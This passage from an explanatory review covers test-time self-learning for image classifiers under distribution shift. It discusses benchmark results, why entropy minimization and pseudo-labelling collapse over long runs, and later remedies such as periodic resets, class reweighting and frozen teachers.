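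The gains depended heavily on the type of normalization layer. Before adaptation, a small WideResNet had a lower error on CIFAR-10-C with GroupNorm (18.6%) than with BN (25.8%). ENT reduced the error to 18.0% with GroupNorm and 13.1% with BN. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 with GroupNorm from another project improved only from 55.0% to 54.4% with RPL, and ENT made it worse.

The advice to train only a few parameters did not hold for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Training only the affine layers lowered its mCE from 62.3% to 51.8%, while training all weights lowered it to 43.5%. The authors used DINO, a form of soft pseudo-labelling that had also been used to train the transformer originally, so the result does not show which weights to train with RPL or ENT.

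### ImageNet-D and poor teachers

To test self-learning on shifts other than corruptions, the authors built ImageNet-D out of DomainNet, an existing collection of pictures in six styles. They kept the 164 classes that overlap with ImageNet and matched them to 463 ImageNet classes, so that for a picture labelled "bird", for instance, any of 39 bird species counts as correct. They reused the settings from the held-out corruptions. As a check, they also tried choosing the settings for each style from the other five, which worked worse. The error rates before and after RPL, in percent, were:

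| Style | EfficientNet-L2 before | EfficientNet-L2 after | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 29.2 | 27.9 | 40.1 | 37.3 |
| Painting | 42.7 | 40.9 | 65.1 | 57.8 |
| Clipart | 45.0 | 37.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| Sketch | 56.4 | 51.5 | 82.0 | 73.0 |
| Infograph | 77.9 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 85.1 |
| Quickdraw | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

For EfficientNet-L2, the damage on Infograph cancelled the gains elsewhere. Its average error, scaled by AlexNet's as in the mCE, was 67.2% both before and after adaptation. The authors suggest that high initial error produced poor pseudo-labels. The plain ResNet-50's mistakes show how this could happen. It often labelled clip art as "comic book", infographics as "website" and sketches as "envelope", so it was recognizing the picture's style instead of its object. Training on such labels would reinforce those mistakes.

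But initial error cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 started with a higher error on Infograph than EfficientNet-L2 and still improved. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix also improved, with its error falling from 88.1% to 83.2%. Re-estimated statistics account for only 1.4 points of the plain ResNet-50's 4.5-point improvement. EfficientNet-L2 was also adapted under different conditions, with stored BN statistics, batches of 8 and a single pass. The authors did not test which of these differences mattered. A user with an accurate model and a difficult new kind of image could not have predicted from these results whether adaptation would help.

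### Hospital slides, cells and satellite images

The paper's appendix contains the most realistic test, on three tasks from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. In one of them, Camelyon17, a network judges whether the centre of a tissue image contains a tumour, and the test images come from a hospital outside the training data. This resembles the scanner example that opens both papers. Re-estimating the statistics, the simpler method from 2020, raised accuracy from 63.1% to 88.0%, which was most of the gain. RPL reached 91.0% and ENT 91.6%. The authors chose the learning rate and the number of passes using labelled images from another hospital outside the training data, and a real user might not have such images.

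Self-learning failed on the other two tasks, whose test data mix many sources. On RxRx1, where the network identifies genetic treatments from microscope images of cells, accuracy fell from 29.7% to 29.4%. On FMoW, a set of satellite images from several continents, it fell from 52.9% to about 52%. The authors attribute both failures to the mixing and conclude that self-learning, like BN adaptation, works best when the test images share a systematic shift.

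### What web-trained models have already seen

Web-trained models may already have seen images like those in a benchmark, a problem Brendel and colleagues examined in two later papers. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) studies CLIP, a model that learns to match web images with their captions. CLIP recognizes objects in drawings and paintings far better than ImageNet-trained networks. This could be because it learned a more general idea of each object from photographs, or simply because it saw many drawings during training.

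To find out, they sorted 19,000 web images by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers on most of these to sort the rest of a collection of 200 million. They set the classifiers to be strict, so that about 98% of the images accepted as photographs really were photographs. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed stray images from the test sets, and then trained CLIP models from scratch on different mixtures of the same total size:

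| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The proportion lost stayed about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so there is little sign that more photographs would close the gap. The authors conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains. That is somewhat strong, since an accuracy of 17.8% is well above chance and they found that photographs help a little with renditions. They also tested only one kind of shift. Still, the result calls for caution about the 2022 paper's lowest error on ImageNet-R, which came from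 a model with 300 million extra training images. This doubt applies less to the improvement of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, because renditions make up only about 1% of ImageNet.

Li and colleagues ran a test for corruptions similar to the CLIP study's test for artistic styles, but they changed the test images instead of the training set. Their benchmark, LAION-C, applies six artificial distortions at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad classes, giving 131,040 test images. The best model, a large transformer called EVA, classified 67.5% correctly, compared with 55.2% for the best human volunteer and 47.0% for the average volunteer. The chatbots GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, and a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%.

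The experimenters used different distortions in the warm-up so that the volunteers would not adapt to the test distortions during practice. In the main experiment, though, each volunteer saw 300 pictures in a row with the same kind of distortion. The models stayed fixed, so any advantage from this would have gone to the volunteers.

The researchers also checked that the distorted pictures were still recognizable in principle. After training on labelled images with the same distortions, one transformer improved from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures broken into vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Much of the information had therefore survived the distortion, but the network had not learned to use it before this training. The study did not test whether self-learning could recover that information without labels.

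### Where ImageNet-C stands now

The web-trained models that Li and colleagues tested had plateaued at similar scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an image encoder that was the most robust on ImageNet-C among those its developers compared. They trained a simple classifier on its fixed features and used no test-time adaptation. Pre-training may therefore now provide much of the robustness that adaptation provided in 2022.

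However, training on huge datasets does not guarantee robustness. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP classifies only 25.7% of ImageNet-C images correctly, and adaptation raises this to 26.3%. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026). They found that everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes, alter the models' image features enough to hurt later classification.

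Entropy minimization is still the foundation of most methods that adapt to a changing stream of images, according to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. *DOME* (2026) combines it with a learned description of the domain and reports 66.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, just above two rival methods at 66.4% and 66.3%. RPL now serves mainly as a baseline. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026), where one corruption follows another, RPL lowers the average error on ImageNet-C from 55.8% to 48.4%, while a 2026 method called M2A lowers it to 42.4%.

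## Why self-learning collapses over time

Entropy minimization raises the probability of whichever class is already ahead, right or wrong. With two classes this is easy to see. Let *y* be the network's output for an image and *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ʸ) the probability it gives to the first class. The slope of the entropy *H* is

$$\frac{dH}{dy} = -y\,p(1-p).$$

Training moves *y* in the direction that lowers the entropy. It raises a *y* of 0.5, which gives the first class a probability of 62%, and lowers a *y* of −0.5 by the same amount. The correct label does not appear in the formula. The change in *y* is largest at about 82% confidence and shrinks as the network approaches certainty.

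Each step of self-learning starts from the more confident outputs that the last step produced, so the process reinforces itself. It mostly helped over the one to five passes that Rusak and colleagues used, but longer runs can leave the network less accurate than before adaptation, which most researchers call collapse.

### The two-point model

Rusak and colleagues studied this loop in a model small enough to solve. (Luisa Eck and Steffen Schneider developed it, according to the contribution statement.) The network is a single list of weights **w**, and there are only two images, **x**₁ and **x**₂, with outputs *y*₁ = **x**₁·**w** and *y*₂ = **x**₂·**w**. Under ordinary entropy minimization, the first output changes at the rate

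$$\dot y_1 = \lVert \mathbf{x}_1\rVert^2\, g(y_1) + (\mathbf{x}_1\!\cdot\mathbf{x}_2)\, g(y_2), \qquad g(y) = y\,p(1-p),$$

and the second follows the same rule with the images swapped. The first term is the image's own push towards certainty. The second comes from the other image, and it is large when the two images are similar.

Suppose both images have length 1 and their product is 0.8, with outputs of 1.5 and −0.5. On its own, the second image's output would fall at a rate of 0.12, but the first image pushes it up at 0.18, so it rises and soon crosses into the first image's class. This corrects a mistake if the two images show the same thing and the network classified the first one correctly, but if the network misclassified the first image, the error spreads to the second.

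The authors used the model to ask when the outputs shrink to zero, so that the network gives both classes 50% for every image. They divide the outputs by a temperature before computing probabilities, and a higher temperature gives less confident probabilities. The student has temperature τₛ and the teacher τₜ. Near zero, the push on an output *y* is proportional to

$$\frac{y}{4\tau_s}\left(\frac{1}{\tau_t}-\frac{1}{\tau_s}\right) \;\text{for pseudo-labels,} \qquad \frac{y}{4\tau_s}\left(\frac{2}{\tau_t}-\frac{1}{\tau_s}\right) \;\text{for entropy minimization.}$$

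The factor of 2 appears because entropy minimization also trains the teacher's probabilities, while pseudo-labelling holds them fixed. Outputs move away from zero when the bracket is positive, which requires a student temperature above the teacher's for pseudo-labelling and above half the teacher's for entropy minimization.

Standard entropy minimization sets both temperatures to 1 and so meets the condition. Hard pseudo-labels correspond to a teacher temperature of almost zero and also meet it. For soft pseudo-labels with equal temperatures, the bracket is zero and the model makes no prediction. In experiments on CIFAR-10-C, the temperatures that helped and those that hurt fell roughly where the model predicts, even though it has only two images.

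This result does not rule out the kind of collapse that matters most in practice, in which a network becomes certain that nearly every image belongs to one or a few classes. In the two-point model, the entropy is zero when the outputs are large with opposite signs, but also when both are large and positive, which puts both images in the first class. The loss is the same in both cases. Temperatures that drive the outputs away from zero drive them towards one of these cases, but the theorem does not show which.

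### How long is too long

In their abstract, the authors call self-learning "robust to hyperparameter choices". Further on, they report that both ENT and RPL collapse after a certain number of passes, and they name the learning rate and the stopping point as the most critical settings. Their tuning runs with ResNet-50 on the held-out corruptions, where the unadapted network has an mCE of 69.5%, show how critical:

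| Passes through the images | ENT, rate 0.001 | ENT, rate 0.01 | RPL, rate 0.001 | RPL, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (new BN statistics only) | 60.2 | 60.2 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 72.5 | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 51.0 | 112.9 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| 5 | 53.5 | 131.2 | 48.9 | 76.3 |

At the lower learning rate, RPL was still improving after five passes, while ENT had been getting worse since the first. At the higher rate, both ended up worse than no adaptation, and ENT did worse than AlexNet. EfficientNet-L2 was just as sensitive to the learning rate. RPL lowered its held-out error from 25.5% to 21.4% at the best rate but raised it to 58.2% at ten times that rate.

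The abstract's claim is fair for the exponent *q* in RPL, but not for the learning rate or the duration of adaptation. The authors tuned these on labelled images, while a factory camera has no labels and no final pass over the data. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that instability over longer periods is an important limitation and that their way of choosing settings may not work for every shift.

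### Forgetting and overconfidence

Adaptation can reduce accuracy on clean images even when it stops before collapse. Brendel and his co-authors tested ResNet-50s on clean images after adapting them to corrupted ones. They first re-estimated the BN statistics on the clean images, so that any loss would come from the trained affine parameters. Accuracy was 74.2% without self-learning. After adaptation to the worst severity, it averaged 69.8% with RPL and 68.0% with ENT. After adaptation to the mildest severity, there was no loss, and RPL gained half a point. A system that adapts to a sandstorm would therefore be somewhat less accurate once the air clears, unless it can return to a saved copy of its original weights.

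Self-learning also makes models overconfident. A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across predictions grouped by confidence. On ImageNet-C, self-learning raised this error from 2.3 to 10.6 on average and from 2.9 to 18.7 at the worst severity. This matters when people use confidence to decide which cases to check by hand.

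These calibration figures need some caution because the version revised for the journal's reviewers gives identical numbers for RPL and ENT at every severity, down to the standard deviations. The two methods differ in accuracy, so this is probably a copying error, in which case the figures belong to only one of them. Both methods very likely do hurt calibration, since the paper cites an earlier study in which both kinds of method did so, and a loss that rewards confidence would be expected to have that effect.

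Re-estimating the BN statistics has the opposite effect. Burns and Steinhardt found that it cut ResNet-50's calibration error from 12.0 to 5.2 on ImageNet-C, and from 30.9 to 12.9 on ImageNet pictures with altered textures. The two papers report very different calibration errors for an unadapted ResNet-50 on the same benchmark (12.0 and 2.3), and neither explains the difference, so 5.2 can't be compared directly with 10.6, and only the directions of change are comparable.

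### RDumb and streams of 7.5 million images

Most early tests restarted the network from its original weights for each corruption, which hides slow damage. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested networks without these restarts. Brendel is not an author of *RDumb*, but Schneider and Matthias Bethge worked on it and on both Brendel papers.

They built a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which each image carries two corruptions. One gradually weakens while the other strengthens, as when fog turns to rain, and then a third corruption replaces the first. A fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret if some stretches were much harder than others, so they measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on 463 million corrupted images and chose sequences of corruptions along which it stays nearly constant, at about 34%, 17% or 2%. Each stream has 7.5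 million images, ten times as many as the usual test, which runs the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C one after another.

They reported average accuracy over the three CCC difficulties and two shorter sequences. These are some of the results for ResNet-50, in percent:

| Method | ImageNet-C sequence | 3D corruption sequence | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 31.5 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 | 20.5 |
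| BN adaptation | 31.5 | 35.7 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 | 28.9 |
| RPL | 21.8 | 30.0 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 24.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 43.6 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 | 35.5 |
| Reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5 | 45.2 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 | 37.9 |

BN adaptation beat RPL on all five. It trains nothing and carries nothing over between batches, so errors have nowhere to build up.

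The comparison puts RPL at a slight disadvantage. Press and colleagues ran it at a learning rate of 0.005 with batches of 64, while Rusak and colleagues had used a rate of 0.001 with batches of 128 for the same network, and higher rates cause collapse sooner. A lower rate might have delayed the collapse but probably would not have prevented it, since Tent collapsed at a rate of only 0.00025.

The best-performing method, which gives the paper its name, restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. Between resets it uses the loss from ETA, a version of EATA without the penalty that holds the weights near their starting values. ETA alone scored 43.8% on the ImageNet-C sequence and looked stable, but on medium CCC it fell to 1.1%, while the same loss with resets reached 38.9%.

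Resetting loses little accuracy because adaptation is fast. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. The exact reset interval also mattered little, since accuracy on held-out corruptions stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps.

Resets limit how long errors can accumulate, but adaptation can still do harm between resets. On hard CCC, a Swin transformer (a network that compares patches within small windows of the image) scored 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with adaptation and resets. Resets also discard useful adaptation when the shift has not changed, such as when a lens stays dirty.

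Collapse may not appear on small benchmarks. Tent did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images, so stability on ten classes is weak evidence of stability on a thousand.

The researchers built a toy example to see how early success can turn into failure. It had two clouds of points, one per class, and a classifier made of a BN layer followed by a single linear layer. They rotated the clouds slightly and added noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. With moderate noise, entropy minimization reached a good direction and stayed there. With strong noise, it reached the good direction, then moved past it and settled on the direction of the noise. Points spread widely along that direction, so most lie far from the decision boundary and the classifier labels them with high confidence, even though their position along it has almost nothing to do with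 their class.

The trained weights also kept growing in the toy example and in a ResNet-50. In the ResNet-50, the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so large weights would be a poor early warning of collapse.

### What happens to the images inside the network

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found that the early gains do not depend only on learning from images the network already classifies correctly. They set aside some ImageNet-C images with medium Gaussian noise for testing, then removed from the rest every image the network had classified correctly at the start, which was 45% of the set. Tent still raised accuracy on the test images by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when nothing was removed. When they also removed every image whose correct label was among the network's ten likeliest guesses, the gain was still 7.9 points.

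The correct predictions therefore matter much less than one would expect. The ImageNet-A result seems to contradict this, since a ResNet-50 also started with every label wrong there and learned nothing. The results probably differ because all the images in the noise experiment shared one corruption, while those in ImageNet-A have no shift in common.

Press and colleagues looked for an explanation in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each image just before the final layer. They tracked these over 50,000 steps of Tent, using images from 16 broad classes under many corruptions. The embeddings formed tighter clusters in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling, so tightness alone does not show whether Tent is improving accuracy.

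While accuracy rose, the clusters stayed near the average embeddings of clean images from the same classes. Later they drifted away, and the further they drifted, the more accuracy fell (correlation −0.79). Tent keeps the final layer fixed, so that layer still classifies embeddings as if the clusters had not moved.

Measuring this drift requires clean images for comparison, which are usually unavailable during test-time adaptation. The researchers instead adapt the network for 1,000 steps and count how many of the first 1,000 test images change their predicted class, giving more weight to changes in predictions that had been confident. Many changes suggest that the network was inaccurate to begin with. After fitting a curve on ordinary ImageNet images and held-out corruptions, they estimated accuracy on 23 datasets with an average error of 5.75 percentage points, compared with 8.17 for the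 next best method.

On Infograph, one of the hardest styles in ImageNet-D, the estimate for a ResNet-50 was off by only 3.6 points. So a user could learn from it that a new set of images is very hard for the model, but not whether adaptation would help. The estimate was much worse on ImageNet-A, where it was off by 21.6 points.

### Merged clusters

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, argue that the trouble begins before adaptation does. A shift can push images of several classes into the region that the fixed final layer assigns to one class. Entropy minimization then tightens the merged group as if it were a single class and draws in more images from its edges. They compared how often networks predicted a class before and after adaptation, on tissue slides from different hospitals and on ImageNet-C:

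| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Slides, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Medium Gaussian noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Strongest fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The network presumably responds to fog much as it does to steam. The hospital 5 result is more worrying, because the adapted network classified every slide as normal when half of them contained tumours. At hospital 4, where the initial skew was milder, adaptation reduced it. These cases suggest that entropy minimization is dangerous when the network predicts one class far too often before adaptation. Users can check for this without labels, at least where they know roughly how common each class should be.

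Their remedy divides each image's loss by the number of classes times the share of recent predictions that went to that image's predicted class. In the fog example, an image that the network calls a geyser gets a weight of 1/(1,000 × 0.255), or about 0.004, while an image assigned to a class with an even share of 0.1% gets a weight of 1. This stops the largest class from dominating training. Tent's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance, on many pairs of hospitals, but the reweighted version's did not on any. This is better evidence for the explanation than the table, because removing the supposed cause prevented the collapse.

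Nielen and colleagues also tested the method on the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C, using a ResNet-50 with GroupNorm, which can work with a single image at a time. Two of the rival methods were ROID, which keeps averaging the adapted weights with the original ones, and DeYO, which trains only on images that pass a test of whether the prediction depends on the object's shape. Accuracy in percent was:

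| Setting | Unadapted | Tent | ROID | DeYO | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption at a time | 31.4 | 32.2 | 46.8 | 44.1 | 49.7 |
| All corruptions mixed | 31.4 | 32.1 | 37.6 | 39.4 | 43.0 |
| Class frequencies shifting over time | 31.4 | 30.3 | 2.7 | 44.1 | 46.8 |
| Batches of one image | 31.4 | 30.8 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 41.6 |

Adaptation with a batch of one is therefore possible, although ROID failed completely at it and DeYO did better than reweighting.

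The reweighting figures were obtained with a slow running average of the predicted classes. With a faster average, a vision transformer's accuracy under shifting class frequencies dropped from 56.2% to 42.2%, below Tent's 53.0%. On a small set of brain scans, reweighting lowered another transformer's accuracy from 37.2% to 36.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

Unequal class frequencies are the more serious difficulty. The authors acknowledge that their estimate may then be less accurate, and the formula can cause problems even when the estimate is exact. Half of the tissue images in their test contained tumours. If only 2% did, and the network predicted that rate correctly, each image it called a tumour, including false alarms, would get 49 times the weight of each image it called normal. None of their test streams came close to 7.5 million images, so it is unclear whether reweighting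 also stops the slow drift that appears over long runs.

### Freezing the teacher

Many methods try to stay stable by letting the teacher follow the student slowly. Each step sets the teacher's weights to 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the student's. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that this only postpones the problem. After n steps, the original weights' direct share in the teacher is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, with all their errors.

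They compared this slow teacher with one that never changes, using two training losses borrowed from earlier methods. The consistency loss trains the student to agree with the teacher's prediction on an altered copy of the image. The contrastive loss pulls together the features of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images. The student's accuracy, in percent, was:

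| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C sequence once | Repeated 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Consistency, slow teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, frozen teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, slow teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

After one sequence, the teachers perform almost the same, but on the long streams only the frozen one is usable. The best result on CCC is close to the 32.6% average that resets achieved across the benchmark's three difficulty levels in 2023. However, the unadapted scores in the two papers differ by almost a point, so the tests were not quite the same.

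This reverses some of the advice from 2022. Rusak and colleagues favoured frequent teacher updates for RPL, but they tested them over only a few passes through a fixed set of images. Sójka and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their own experiments, where an even slower teacher, which keeps 99.99% of its weights at each step, beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C but fell well below it over 100. The best teacher depends on how long the system will run, which its operator may not know in advance.
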